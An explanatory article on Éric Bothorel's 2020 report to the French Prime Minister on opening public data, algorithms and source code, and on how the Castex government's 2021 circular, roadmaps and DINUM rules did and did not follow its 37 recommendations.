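# Éric Bothorel's 2020 report on public data, algorithms and source code in France

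## French open data by 2020 and the mission to review it

Open data are data that anyone may download and reuse freely. In France the term applies above all to data held by public bodies, from the national company register and property prices to bus timetables and crime figures. French law also treats the source code of the state's software as a public document. The Digital Republic Act (*loi pour une République numérique*) of 7 October 2016 made publication the default, but four years later many public bodies still published little or nothing. In December 2020 Éric Bothorel, a member of the National Assembly, gave Prime Minister Jean Castex a report of more than 200 pages on the reasons for this, with 37 recommendations.

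Because the state cannot put everything it holds online, Bothorel, Combes and Vedel (2020), in *Pour une politique publique de la donnée*, distinguish open data from data sharing and secure access. In data sharing, a named recipient, such as another ministry, gets a copy. In secure access, an approved user analyses sensitive data on the holder's server without taking a copy. Many of the officials they met thought openness meant only open data, and never considered releasing a sensitive file to a few people under safeguards.

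### Data, source code and algorithms

An order of 22 December 1981 defines data as information in a conventional form that makes it easier to process. Source code is a set of instructions that a computer can execute. Bothorel and colleagues define an algorithm as a finite and unambiguous series of steps that produces a result from given inputs, a definition they take from the CNIL, the French data protection authority. An algorithm in this sense need not involve a computer.

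They compare the algorithm to a recipe and the code to its execution in the kitchen. Publishing the recipe is a first step in transparency, but it doesn't guarantee that the cook followed it. Outsiders can check this by reading the code, provided the published version is the one the administration runs.

A "public algorithm" is an administrative procedure, at least partly computerised, that contributes to decisions about citizens. To allocate nursery places, for example, a computer sorts the applications and then a committee decides. Most public source code isn't involved in such decisions, and when it is, the people affected can learn little from the code alone. Pôle emploi, the public employment service, published the code of its job-search tool La Bonne Boîte with a short video explaining how the algorithm works.

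### From a right to ask to a duty to publish

The law of 17 July 1978 gave citizens a right to obtain administrative documents on request. Anyone whose request is refused or ignored can ask the CADA (Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs) for an opinion, which often takes months, and then go to an administrative court. Administrative documents include reports, statistics, minutes, instructions and correspondence produced in the course of a public service, even when a private company runs it.

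In January 2015 the CADA ruled that the source code of the program that simulates the calculation of income tax was an administrative document, which the administration had to release, and also public information, which the recipient could freely reuse. The state opened the code in 2016, and the Digital Republic Act added source code to the statutory list of administrative documents. The EU's 2019 directive on open data does not cover computer programs, but lets each member state decide whether to include them.

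Under the 1978 law, citizens had to request documents. The larger change of 2016 was that the Digital Republic Act required administrations with more than 50 full-time-equivalent staff, and local authorities with more than 3,500 inhabitants, to publish without being asked. The duty covers documents that they already release on request, the documents in each body's directory of public information, regularly updated databases, and regularly updated data of economic, social, health or environmental interest.

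None of these headings mentions source code. Bothorel and colleagues concede that, on a strict reading, publication by default covers only data, and code has to be released only when someone requests it. They prefer a broader reading, which they think better fits Parliament's intention and the CADA's opinions. The difference matters because people can't request a program they don't know exists. Bothorel and colleagues write that the directory of public information meets this need "in theory".

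Reuse is free of charge in principle. A public body may charge for reuse only if it has to cover a substantial part of its costs from its own revenue, and a decree must list any state data subject to a fee. In 2020 three institutes were allowed to charge: the mapping agency IGN, the weather service Météo-France and the naval hydrographic service SHOM. The state and its administrative agencies may not charge one another for documents.

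There are many exceptions to openness. Some protect the secrecy of government deliberations, national defence, foreign policy and pending court cases. Others protect private life, medical records and business secrets, which only the person or firm concerned may see. Officials must black out protected passages and release the rest, unless redaction would distort the document or be too complex. Personal data may go online only after anonymisation, unless a law or regulation authorises publication, the people concerned consent, or a decree lists the type of document, as with building permits. Property sale prices, the most reused dataset on the national portal data.gouv.fr, became public through a specific authorisation of this kind.

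Security is the most disputed ground for refusal. The 2016 act that gave source code its new status also exempted documents whose release would endanger the security of the administration's information systems. April (2020), the French association for free software, asked the mission to propose repealing this exemption. It called the exemption disproportionate and traced it to a "fantasy" of security through obscurity, arguing that open code makes systems safer. April also admitted that, after four years, the exemption's effect on publication was hard to measure. It based its case on the technical argument and on the political signal that a repeal would send.

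Workload can also justify a refusal. In April 2019 the CADA advised against a request for all the releasable contents of Chorus, a finance ministry application, for the years 2012 to 2017, because sorting them would have amounted to building a new database. In July it accepted that the family benefits fund, the CNAF, could not extract the source code of its old and complex system without disproportionate effort. Additional sector rules are stricter for health data and more generous for environmental data, which an official can withhold only after weighing the interest of publishing it.

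### The mission of June 2020

In July 2019 Faure-Muntian (2019), a member of Parliament for the Loire, had already complained about the results. She cited findings by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, and asked the Prime Minister what the state's digital directorate had done to make public data and source code available free of charge. The question lapsed when her term ended in 2022.

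Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned the review in a letter of 22 June 2020. He resigned on 3 July, and Castex took office the same day (Fouilleron, Monteils and colleagues, 2020, *Chronique de l'administration*). According to April, the review's purpose was to analyse the strategic and financial opportunities of opening public data and source code by default, and the obstacles to remove. An extract translated into English in *Some comments about the Bothorel mission in France* (Fermigier, 2021) lists the opportunities Philippe had in mind, including strategic autonomy, influence, and contributions to critical infrastructure and digital commons. The extract also sets a second task, which was to find out how to speed up the opening or sharing of "data of general interest" from the private sector. These are privately held data that could serve a public purpose, and the term has no settled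 legal definition.

Philippe thus took openness by default as given and asked what was hindering it. In a later reply recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the government described the aim more loosely as a "qualitative and quantitative leap" in data policy.

Bothorel represented the fifth constituency of Côtes-d'Armor, in Brittany, for La République en Marche, President Emmanuel Macron's party. He had already sent the government written questions about open data. According to the records of the Assemblée nationale, ministers had replied that openness by default was a "legal reversal" that would change officials' daily work.

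Bothorel worked with two senior officials. Stéphanie Combes directed the Health Data Hub, a platform that a 2019 law set up to give researchers and other professionals access to health data. The Hub was one of the bodies whose model the mission had to assess. Renaud Vedel, a prefect, was the national coordinator for artificial intelligence. Ten other people supported them, several from the state's inspectorates.

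The team held more than 200 hearings between July and December, and Fermigier puts the number of people heard at 358. More than 50 administrations and public operators sent written observations. The mission also asked the CNIL, its European counterpart and the finance ministry's lawyers for legal opinions. At its request, the Treasury's economic services surveyed nine countries, including Canada and Taiwan. The replies fill a separate volume, *Annexes* (2020).

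On 8 October the mission published an interim report and opened an online consultation, which ran until 9 November. It drew 545 registered accounts, 108 proposals, 418 comments and 1,753 expressions of support. These figures reflect who mobilised more than they reflect public opinion, since April and the CNLL, the federation of open-source companies, had called on their supporters to take part. April's four proposals alone collected 663 of the 1,753 expressions of support. Participants most often endorsed the interim finding that data culture and skills were lacking, followed by the finding that public bodies see openness as a danger. Comments on general-interest data were mostly distrustful, and many raised the risk of surveillance if the state used private companies' data.

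The team finished its report on 11 December. On 23 December, the Prime Minister's office announced that Castex had received and published it (Hôtel de Matignon, 2020). The same day, Bothorel (2020) posted the mission's documents on data.gouv.fr under the title *Mission politique publique de la donnée*.

### How much France had published

France ranked second in the OECD's index of open government data and third in the European Data Portal's. The prime minister's office attributed both rankings to "remarkable" implementation and spoke of isolated shortcomings. Bothorel and his colleagues were much more critical, noting that France had made most of its progress in the rankings before 2017 and that only a minority of public bodies complied with the 2016 act.

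Their main evidence is the activity on data.gouv.fr. Public bodies and other contributors added 1,637 datasets in 2014, 11,085 in 2017 and 4,362 in 2019. Of all the datasets on the site, 52% had not been updated for more than a year. Among those from central administrations, 60% had not been updated for a year and 35% had not been updated for four years. Documentation was also thin, with 22% of the datasets described in fewer than 180 characters.

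Part of the peak in new datasets, and part of the fall after 2017, probably reflects how data.gouv.fr collected data rather than any change in officials' willingness to publish. Regional and departmental offices of the state supplied most of the new datasets between 2015 and 2017. Those from the ecology ministry were mainly local land-use plans, which data.gouv.fr collected automatically from the ministry's catalogues. That supply shrank when a collection service was no longer maintained and the plans moved to a specialised site. Some producers had also moved to local portals, and others offered their data through programming interfaces that the portal's counts do not capture well.

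Central administrations supplied only 12.6% of the datasets. Bothorel and colleagues warn against reading much into such shares, since there are far more local authorities than ministries and the number of files is a poor measure of the effort behind them. The replies to their questionnaire are more informative, as several central administrations did not feel "concerned" by it and one directorate-general answered that it produced no data because it was not a statistical service.

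No complete inventory of public data exists, so the mission could not calculate what proportion was open. The evidence therefore cannot support a single figure for the whole state, such as "fewer than a quarter".

Local government is easier to count, because the law sets a threshold and Opendata France, an association of local authorities, keeps a tally. In October 2020, 589 local authorities published open data, against 101 four years earlier. About 4,600 had a duty to do so. But 86 of the 589 were communes with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants, which published without any obligation. Without them the compliance rate comes to about 11%. All the regions published something, as did some 60% of the departments. Among communes the rate depended heavily on size:

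| Population of commune | Communes | Publishing open data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 to 5,000 | 961 | 24 | 2% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 1,175 | 66 | 6% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 538 | 57 | 11% |
| 20,000 to 50,000 | 338 | 72 | 21% |
| 50,000 to 80,000 | 72 | 17 | 24% |
| 80,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 7 | 44% |

People who spoke to the mission blamed a lack of staff, money and digital knowledge in small town halls, where the duty to publish seemed to "fall from the sky". The tally also sets a low bar, since it counts an authority as open whether it publishes a handful of datasets or several hundred.

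Source code was further behind, and the figures for it are less reliable. A catalogue kept by Etalab, the open data department of the interministerial digital directorate (DINUM), listed 5,679 code repositories in December 2020, 29% of them from research. Bothorel and colleagues state that 61% of public code was on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but their own count of 4,072 repositories out of 5,655 gives 72%. Automatic checks found a licence for only 31% of the repositories, though such checks miss some licences. Without a licence, a reuser cannot be sure what the law allows.

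The mission also questioned public bodies directly, and nineteen gave usable answers about code. Together, they went from 5 published programs in 2015 to 66 in 2020, 31 of them from the statistics institute INSEE. The mission noted that the bodies that replied were mostly those with progress to report, and even among them, eight had published no code.

Hardly any public bodies had an open data strategy. The Treasury, for instance, released its three economic models in 2018 after an association, Ouvre-boîte, took the matter to the CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents. Few outsiders could work with the models because they were written in lesser-known programming languages, so the Treasury began translating them into more common ones.

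Several institutions told the mission that open code would make their systems vulnerable. Yet the two public producers of code whose work had been bookmarked by the most GitHub users were the atomic energy commission (CEA) and the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), which have more to protect than most institutions. Fear of criticism seems to have mattered at least as much. One developer told Etalab that managers thought others might hold published code against them, while the developer saw "brains ready to help me".

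## What the report recommended in December 2020

Bothorel and colleagues concluded that France should keep the goal it had set in 2016 but change its method. In their view, the state was stuck debating whether to be open, and the disappointing results were no reason to give up, because most public bodies had never fully applied the law. Many of their 37 recommendations were modest, and they thought the government could carry these out within a year.

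The mission first had to explain why public bodies should open their data. Officials complained that nobody had told them why they should publish it, and few public bodies knew who reused their files. The largest figure the mission offered came from a study by the consultancy Capgemini for the European Data Portal, which valued the products and services that open data enriched or made possible at €184 billion across the EU in 2019. France's share was €28 billion, or 1.19% of GDP. Capgemini had combined earlier macroeconomic estimates with a selection of use cases, so the figure is a rough order of magnitude, and the mission urged caution because of the pandemic.

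The mission estimated that making SIRENE, the national company register, free in 2017 had released €88 million of value to the economy. Before then, the register brought in about €10 million from some 500 regular users, or €20,000 each. The mission multiplied that €20,000 by the 4,400 regular users the register had by 2020. The result is probably too high, because it assumes that the new users value the data as much as those who had been willing to pay. The mission recommended a proper evaluation of the economic, social and scientific effects (no. 3).

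Some of those consulted feared that large foreign platforms would capture most of this value. Bothorel and colleagues replied that reserving the data for French or European users would not stop companies that already hold vast amounts of personal data, and that only regulation could. Closed data also hurt French users. Researchers at Inserm, the national medical research institute, studied the side effects of medicines with poorer-quality American data because the French data were so hard to obtain.

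Lost income was another worry. The naval hydrographic service still earned about €7 million a year from selling data, Météo-France about €2 million and the mapping agency IGN €1.1 million. The mission called this income a rent and wanted the government to review the remaining reuse fees, but none of its numbered recommendations covers those fees.

### Enforcement and leadership

The 2016 act gave citizens few ways to force a reluctant body to publish. Between 2017 and 2020 the association Ouvre-boîte made 98 requests for data and code, and the administration did not reply to about 80% of them. Ouvre-boîte referred 77% of its requests to the CADA and had to take 41% to court. By its own count, 12% succeeded through the CADA and 7% through the courts. Because Ouvre-boîte is a campaigning association, its requests may be harder than average.

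In 2019 the CADA took an average of 176 days to give an opinion, although the legal limit is one month, and its opinions do not bind the administration. Applicants who win do not always get usable data. After the French football federation lost before the CADA and then in court over its database of incidents at matches, it sent the applicant a file with badly named columns and no explanation.

The CADA could already punish people who reuse public data unlawfully, but not administrations that withhold them. Recommendation 12 would give it that power, though the mission did not specify what form the sanctions should take. Because the CADA had only about 16 full-time staff for 6,786 referrals in 2019, Bothorel and colleagues suggested sending it fewer simple cases. Applicants for documents that are plainly releasable, such as electoral rolls and building permits, could go to court without asking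 the CADA first. The 1,600 officials who handle access requests inside administrations would settle more of them themselves. The harder cases, which concern whole databases, would need two more posts.

Sanctions only reach bodies that someone has pursued. For the others, the mission counted on political leadership, and it cited two countries where open data had suffered without it. The United Kingdom fell from 4th to 20th place in the OECD's open data index between 2017 and 2019, after the subject dropped off the political agenda. Estonia, one of the world's most advanced digital states, ranked only 24th because its politicians saw little use in open data.

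The director of DINUM also served as chief data administrator and had about a dozen other duties. The director told the mission that DINUM should support the ministries' efforts rather than drive them, and saw data as serving other policies rather than needing a policy of its own. Bothorel and colleagues partly agreed, but argued that an administration cannot foresee who will need its data, so someone has to listen to users outside it and set common rules.

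The report cited the property price database as an example. When the tax administration opened it in 2019, it left out three fields that authorised users had been able to see since 2011, including one that shows the type of transaction. The administration made this decision alone, and the mission saw no reason to think these fields would make it easier to identify anyone.

The mission asked the Prime Minister to take charge of the policy and to set out its principles in a circular (no. 4). The Prime Minister would also appoint a full-time chief data administrator, whose responsibilities would include algorithms and source code (no. 5). Ministerial data administrators would get a standard job description, a mission letter signed by their ministers, and adequate resources (no. 9). In 2020 they had on average 2.5 staff and €300,000 a year, and the tax administration devoted half a post to the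 task. Only a minority of the ministerial administrators considered source code part of their job.

### Source code and the security argument

For source code, the mission recommended a free software office of three or four people inside DINUM, to help administrations release their own code and reuse others' code (no. 8). Free software is software that anyone may use, study, modify and share. The mission expected savings, since two administrations often struggle with the same problem without knowing it. After DINUM published the code of its tool for putting official forms online, ADULLACT, an association that promotes free software in local government, could offer the tool to local authorities. Since 2003, the town of Arles has developed a program for managing cemetery plots, which it shares with other town halls.

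April (2021), in *Rapport Bothorel se donner les moyens des ambitions grâce au logiciel libre*, welcomed the mission's view of free software as a pillar of data policy and called on the Prime Minister to finally act, eight years after a circular on the use of free software in government.

The cybersecurity agency ANSSI said there was minimal risk that published source code would show attackers where to strike, because attackers make little use of it. Its director, Guillaume Poupard, worried more that secrecy gives institutions a false sense of security, so they fail to learn of their own weaknesses. ANSSI itself publishes the code for OpenCTI, a tool for organising knowledge about cyberthreats, so that other specialists can improve it. It developed the tool with the EU's computer emergency response team.

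ANSSI is more guarded about data and recommends a risk analysis before each release. It gives the example of local authorities that used to state on their websites which software versions their servers ran. This pointed attackers to known flaws and was of no particular use to anyone else.

Until then administrations had judged such risks themselves, and nobody consulted ANSSI, even when a refusal on security grounds reached the CADA. Recommendation 15 would allow the CADA and the CNIL to ask ANSSI for an opinion when they had serious doubts, and the chief data administrator could request audits of sensitive free software. April had earlier called for the security exemption to be repealed. Bothorel and colleagues left it in place but proposed that a specialist be able to test claims made under it.

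Such a test might help with the income tax program. The tax administration still withheld part of the code on security grounds, and researchers at Inria, the national institute for computer science, had to sign an agreement to study all of it.

### Public algorithms and Parcoursup

Access to code matters most when a program helps to decide what happens to people. The mission's main example is Parcoursup, the national platform for admission to higher education. The state publishes some of its code and updates it every year. (Bothorel and colleagues date the first publication to 2017, which looks like a slip, since the law that set the admission rules dates from March 2018.)

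The published code is only a small part of the platform's code, and it covers only some of the algorithms that determine where students go. Before an admissions committee examines the applications, a university may pre-rank them by its own criteria, known as "local algorithms". Universities do not publish these. A rejected applicant could therefore read all the published code without learning why a university ranked someone else higher.

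The education code entitles applicants to the criteria and academic reasons behind the decision on their own application, but only on request and after the decision. In June 2018 the students' union UNEF asked the University of the Antilles for the computer documents it used to examine applications. An administrative court ordered the university to hand them over, but in June 2019 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the university owed an explanation only to the applicants themselves.

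The Cour des comptes took the opposite position in February 2020 and recommended making all local algorithms public. Two months later, the Constitutional Council upheld the restriction on the condition that each institution publish the criteria it applied and state how far it used algorithms once admissions are over.

The Digital Republic Act had already obliged administrations to be transparent about the algorithms behind individual decisions and to explain those decisions. The mission described the problem precisely, but its recommendations do little to address it. None of the 37 deals directly with this duty. The first comes closest, proposing a public debate to define the principles of security and transparency that should bind the state. The job titles of the proposed data administrators would also mention algorithms.

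The report's interviews suggest why a firmer proposal might have helped. One local authority would not publish its algorithm for allocating nursery places because the subject was sensitive and elected officials would first have to clarify the criteria. In the Valence and Romans area, by contrast, the family benefits fund had put the code for allocating places online, and parents could use a separate procedure to understand the decisions.

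### Three contested openings

Some institutions kept data closed because they feared misunderstanding or criticism. The Institut Pasteur's projections of the Covid-19 epidemic informed the scientific council that advised the government. The council discussed releasing the full models but decided against it because people might misread the results. Its members did explain the models' structure and assumptions. Imperial College London had put its model online in April 2020.

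Bothorel and colleagues thought the refusal protected no real secret. Limited sharing also meant that regional health agencies received the models so late that some built their own. The mission proposed publishing Pasteur's models alongside those of other institutes, with an explanation of their biases, so that the debate would not focus on a single forecast.

The interior ministry raised similar objections about crime statistics. It published some monthly figures only once a year, and some departmental figures only for the whole country. The number of fines for breaking lockdown was announced at press conferences but not published in a usable file. Officials feared that local figures would set off a "competition" in crime, as reports of cars burned on New Year's Eve sometimes had. They also doubted that the public could interpret the data.

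Crime figures are hard to interpret because they partly measure how willing victims are to go to the police. Recorded sexual violence rose after the MeToo movement, for example, which need not mean that there was more of it. One directorate also pointed to a mistake by the Institut Montaigne, a think tank, which had stated that Seine-Saint-Denis, outside Paris, had half as many police officers per inhabitant as the rural department of Indre. Indre hosts a national support command of the gendarmerie, which inflates its numbers.

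The mission attributed this error to published data that were incomplete and badly documented. It recommended opening more crime databases, more often and in greater geographical detail, while suppressing figures so small that they might identify someone. The example supports the case for good documentation more than the case for publishing more data. The mission proposed opening both the crime statistics and the Pasteur models in its summary and case studies, but left them out of its 37 numbered recommendations.

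The obstacle to opening company data was money. The clerks of France's commercial courts are private professionals who perform a public service, and they sell company documents through a joint body called Infogreffe. A 2015 law made the data of the national company register free, but it did not cover court judgments, insolvency proceedings or official company extracts. Each judgment cost €4.93, and buyers had to know the court and the case number to find it. Annual accounts brought in about a third of Infogreffe's turnover of €65 million to €70 million.

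In the cautiously worded recommendation 16, the mission asked the government to check that the law guarantees the opening of all data from public services that private parties run. It also wanted the state to anticipate the clerks' loss of income. Free access to the judgments also faced a technical problem, because the clerks held between 800,000 and 2 million of them as PDF files, which are difficult to anonymise. The mission did not expect their release before mid-2022.

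### Data sharing and secure access

Data that cannot be published may still be useful to another administration or a researcher. Bothorel and colleagues called data sharing within the state "scandalously" low. They met officials at the consumer protection directorate who had to retype data that the tax administration already held. Sometimes open data was the only way for one administration to find out what data another held.

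The report's clearest example concerns the RSA, France's minimum income benefit. Many people began to receive it in 2020, and the state could not tell whether they had work. To find out, a statistician has to match benefit records with employment records, person by person. The social security number is the obvious way to match them, but anyone who has it could also link a person's records across many other files, so the law restricts its use.

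The 2016 act had eased the procedure by allowing a statistical code with no meaning of its own to replace the social security number. The same person has the same code in both files, so a statistician can join the two records without the number. Four years later this procedure still did not work in practice. Recommendation 29 was for the government to put the technical means in place, for official statistics and for scientific and historical research. The RSA is a good example of the mission's claim that the method was at fault, because Parliament had already dealt with the legal side.

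Researchers also struggled to obtain data. One wanted to study workers posted to France by foreign employers and had the approval of the committee that oversees confidential statistics. More than two years after her request, the French administration had still not supplied the data, though Belgium, Luxembourg and Portugal had given her theirs without difficulty. The mission proposed a binding deadline for replies and a right of appeal, and wanted to make consulting the committee optional (no. 30).

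In health research, much of the delay seems to come before an application reaches the regulator, the CNIL. For Covid-19 projects that did not use the Health Data Hub's own platform, the CNIL took a median of nine working days to decide. Preparing the application could take months. Applicants had to vouch for computer security measures they did not control, and one admitted to copying and pasting from an old application. The mission recommended giving the CNIL more staff and having them spend more of their time on advice (no. 13).

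The boldest proposal on personal data was an experimental "sandbox" (no. 28). The CNIL could depart from existing rules to let developers reuse personal data to train AI systems and keep it longer than the original collection permitted. Bothorel and colleagues argued that French start-ups were going abroad for training data, and that France might come to depend on algorithms that did not reflect its values.

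The report described TheraPanacea, a company that uses AI to prepare radiotherapy. It had public backing in July 2020 but did not expect to receive hospital data before the summer of 2021. A sandbox would have solved only part of its problem, since the company also had to negotiate intellectual property terms with each hospital separately. The sandbox proposal is also hard to reconcile with the distrust that the mission had found in its public consultation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, limits what a national experiment can permit, but the mission argued that French law and practice did not yet use all the flexibility the regulation allows.

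### General-interest data

The pandemic had shown why the state might want data from companies. During lockdown, the state used data from the telecoms operator Orange to follow people's movements and data from card payment operators to follow economic activity. It had no general right to such data. Bothorel and colleagues preferred to begin with incentives and agreements rather than a new law creating that right. Forcing companies to share data would need a specific justification and an assessment beforehand (no. 31).

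One reason was that "general-interest data" covers very different situations. A bank that helps the government track a recession and two manufacturers that exchange data within their industry do not need the same rules. The mission judged that the subject was not mature enough for a single law, and the EU was preparing its own legislation. Forcing companies to share data could also infringe their freedom to conduct a business and any property rights in the data.

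Legal uncertainty put off even companies that were willing to share data. Much of their data concerned individuals, so they risked breaching the GDPR by sharing it. French law also treats documents that an administration receives in the course of its public service as administrative documents. A company might therefore wonder whether data it had shared with a ministry could end up with a competitor, despite the protection of business secrets. Recommendation 32 calls for a compliance guide from the CNIL and clearer rules on access to private-sector data held by public bodies.

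The network of data administrators would mediate between ministries and companies (no. 35), and state funding programmes would encourage companies to share data with one another (no. 37). The mission also suggested campaigns to encourage citizens to volunteer their own data for a public purpose (no. 33).

The mission wanted clearer rules on requisition, so that the state could demand private data when an urgent and compelling public interest required it (no. 34). It also asked the government to enforce existing obligations. The 2016 act covered data held by companies that run public services under contract, and gave official statisticians access to some private data. Both provisions had proved difficult to apply, and the mission proposed standard clauses for the service contracts and a study of whether to extend the statisticians' access (no. 36).

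## The government's response in 2021

The Prime Minister's office published the report on 23 December 2020. Bothorel and colleagues had described a general loss of momentum since 2017, but in its accompanying statement the office described "isolated shortcomings". It said the state could remedy these through better careers for its digital and data specialists and a better organised network of data administrators. It added that the government could adopt a principle of data sharing between administrations, and a framework to speed up secure access for researchers and companies. The statement did not mention the CADA or free software.

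Castex promised to present the government's full policy early in 2021, with new decisions on which data and code to open that year and the next. Although the mission had asked the Prime Minister to lead the policy himself, he put Amélie de Montchalin, the minister for public transformation and the civil service, in charge of the follow-up. Reacting on 14 January, the free software association April quoted the mission's fear that, as things stood, nobody would champion or follow its recommendations.

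That month Castex told a press conference that the government would carry out most of the report's recommendations. Fermigier, co-chair of the CNLL, said it was still unclear whether these included the free software office. Professional and academic organisations therefore campaigned for it, notably in an article in *Le Monde* on 17 January.

The director of DINUM, who would have to do much of the work, sounded enthusiastic. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Nadi Bou Hanna, directeur interministériel du numérique* (2021), the record of a hearing on 21 January, he called the recommendations "essential" for the state and said he spent much of his time preparing to carry them out. He spoke most warmly of data sharing. He said it was absurd for social services to ask people for information that the tax administration already had, and that with better sharing the state could offer people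 a benefit without waiting for them to apply.

Bou Hanna favoured free software for practical reasons. Government lawyers had warned him that passing on the state's software to local authorities might breach competition law, whereas anyone could reuse code the state had published under a free licence. But he thought proprietary software could also serve the state well if it offered open interfaces. When the rapporteur, Philippe Latombe, brought up the proposed free software office, Bou Hanna did not commit to creating it. He also did not address the proposal for a full-time chief data administrator, a role he held alongside his main job.

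On 5 February, at a meeting of the interministerial committee for public transformation in Mont-de-Marsan, Castex announced that DINUM would host the office as a "free software and digital commons mission". Fermigier reserved judgement until the administrative details came out.

### The circular of 27 April

Castex set out the promised policy in circular no. 6264/SG of 27 April 2021, addressed to all ministers and regional prefects. Météo-France later reprinted it in an exam paper for future engineers, *Concours interne pour le recrutement d'élèves ingénieurs des travaux de la météorologie* (2024). Castex's tone had changed since December. He wrote that France was at the top of the international rankings, but that Bothorel had shown it needed to redouble its efforts. He admitted that data sharing between administrations still too often met obstacles and delays.

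A circular is an instruction within the administration. According to a government reply recorded by the Assemblée nationale, some circulars inform the public of how officials interpret the rules, while others organise the government's own work. Castex could therefore use a circular to tell ministers whom to appoint and what to plan, but not to amend the Digital Republic Act, add to the CADA's powers or give citizens new rights against an administration.

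He also had no power to manage local authorities, which govern themselves. Most of those with a duty to publish were not meeting it, but the circular only asked the minister for territorial cohesion to promote cooperation between local authorities and the state.

Most of the orders to ministers came with a date:

| Deadline | What Castex asked for |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2021 | Each minister appoints a ministerial data administrator. Montchalin presents a strategy for digital jobs across the state, including data and algorithm skills. |
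| 1 July 2021 | Montchalin, with the research minister, draws up a charter to speed up the handling of researchers' requests. |
| 15 July 2021 | Each minister sends a roadmap to Castex and Montchalin. |
| 15 September 2021 | Each ministry publishes its roadmap. |
| 1 December 2021 | A preparatory mission reports on the role of a mediator for general-interest data. |
| 2023 | Public bodies stop charging reuse fees. |

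Castex ordered ministers to set their departments objectives for opening and sharing data, algorithms and source code, and to take these objectives into account when evaluating central directors and the heads of the state's local services. This was potentially his most powerful order, but it had no deadline, and he did not say how much weight the objectives should carry.

He wanted similar clauses in contracts with public agencies, and with the companies, associations and regulated professions (such as commercial court clerks) that perform public services under a ministry's authority. Each regional prefect would also have an adviser on data, algorithms and source code to help the state's local services.

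### How far Castex followed the report

Castex followed the report most closely on organisation. He adopted its proposals for ministerial data administrators, a free software office and a label for departments that produce data. The mission had also asked for resources for the administrators and staff for the office, but the circular contains neither a budget nor a headcount. It requires only that the administrator be senior enough in the ministry to do the job, and refers in general terms to money from the post-pandemic recovery plan.

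The chief data administrator's remit now formally covered algorithms and source code, as the mission had proposed. The mission had also wanted the role to be a full-time post, because DINUM's director, who held it, had many other duties, but Castex left it with the director. The circular probably added to those duties, because any public body could now ask DINUM to step in when it had trouble obtaining data.

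The circular does not mention the CADA. Giving it the power to sanction administrations would have required a law, but adding the two posts the mission wanted for it would not have. In a reaction collected by Moison and Michel (2021) in *On en parle*, the legal news site *Le Monde du Droit* had singled out stronger powers for the CADA as the way to make the right to public data effective. Under the circular, the pressure to publish would come from a director's own superiors, and citizens whose requests went unanswered were no better off than before.

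The mission had proposed a binding deadline and a right of appeal for researchers, but they got a charter instead. It had also expected the ministerial administrators to mediate between the state and companies over general-interest data, but Castex ordered a study of a separate mediator.

Castex went further than the mission on reuse fees. It had only called for a review, but he set a date for ending them. He could do so without Parliament because the law permits such fees but does not require them. The deadline, "by 2023", was imprecise, and Météo-France took it to mean the end of that year. Castex did not explain how the institutes would replace the income.

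### The 63 openings

Two days after the circular, Montchalin announced a list of 63 datasets, data interfaces and source codes that the government would open in 2021 and 2022, with a quarterly timetable. A data interface, or API, lets one computer system query another's data directly. The press release from the Ministère de la Transformation et de la Fonction publiques (2021), *Le Gouvernement poursuit son engagement pour une politique ambitieuse d'ouverture des données*, had a misleading headline. It announced the publication of "63 new datasets", but the ministry had published only the list, and some of the items on it were not datasets.

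The examples in the release were useful and mostly uncontroversial. They included the catchment areas of lower secondary schools, building permits issued to individuals, figures on organic farming in each commune, and the source code of FranceConnect, the service people use to log in to government websites. None involved the disputed crime statistics or the Institut Pasteur's disputed epidemic models. Since 5 February, ministries had already published files on land and premises owned by companies and other legal entities, and pupil numbers by year group and foreign language.

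Outsiders could check the list, which gave it a clear advantage over a general promise. DINUM published a table comparing the announced openings with those that had taken place, and committed to updating it every quarter.

### Roadmaps and common rules

On 27 September, twelve days after the deadline, Montchalin presented 15 ministerial roadmaps. By then 15 data administrators were in place. In *Le Gouvernement poursuit son engagement pour une politique ambitieuse d'ouverture et d'exploitation*, the Ministère de la Transformation et de la Fonction publiques (2021) promised that the roadmaps would spare people from sending the same documents to several administrations and make it easier for researchers to obtain data. It also credited the government's "renewed commitment" for France's high international rankings. Castex's office had already cited those rankings the previous December, four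 months before the circular.

Montchalin made the announcement at the mapping agency IGN, where her ministry was funding two projects. One was a detailed, €21.5 million laser survey of the country. The other was an €11.1 million project to track land use so that the state could limit building on natural and farmed land.

The roadmaps were at different stages, and the circular did not prompt all of them. According to the Ministère de l'Économie, des Finances et de la Relance's *Faire de la donnée un actif stratégique de l'économie, des finances* (2021), the finance ministry wrote the first version of its roadmap in August 2020, before Bothorel finished his report, and updated it in July 2021. The culture ministry started its roadmap in response to the circular. At the end of 2021, an internal committee still had to approve the first version, the Ministère de la Culture's *Feuille de route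 Données et contenus culturels*.

The research ministry planned up to 2024, and its data administrator, Blanc (2021), presented the plan in *Les données et les logiciels de la recherche dans les politiques nationales*. Inno3, a consultancy quoted by Moison and Michel, thought Bothorel's report had already helped in this field by making clear that research data and code count as administrative documents and are subject to the same duty of openness.

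DINUM set common rules for all the ministries in a note of 23 September, the *Cadre interministériel d'administration de la donnée* (2021). The ministries had been due to publish their roadmaps eight days earlier. Bou Hanna signed the note as both director of DINUM and chief data administrator.

The rules on source code were the most ambitious. Ministries had to make new programs open by default and write them with publication in mind. The exceptions were proven intellectual property constraints and the settings and secrets that an application's security depends on. For older programs, ministries were to prioritize code that mattered for government transparency or that others could reuse. This was more than the Digital Republic Act required on a strict reading.

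The note also went beyond Bothorel's recommendations on public algorithms by requiring ministries to inventory the algorithmic systems that make decisions about individuals, except those covered by legal secrecy.

Other rules were looser. Ministries had to answer public-sector researchers "without delay", but DINUM set no specific deadline. A data administrator who did not handle source code and algorithms could name another contact for them, which preserved a division of labour that the mission had wanted to end.

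Bou Hanna planned to bring the administrators together every six months, and DINUM would check compliance when it reviewed the state's large digital projects. He had few other means of enforcement. At the January hearing he had compared DINUM to a team captain and explained that each minister was responsible for their own ministry's computer systems.

### The objections of the free software groups

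April's main worry was staffing. In January it had warned that the free software office would achieve nothing without people working on it full time, and that the government might simply add the task to DINUM's existing duties. Moison and Michel report that after the circular, April spoke of a first step in the right direction and repeated the warning.

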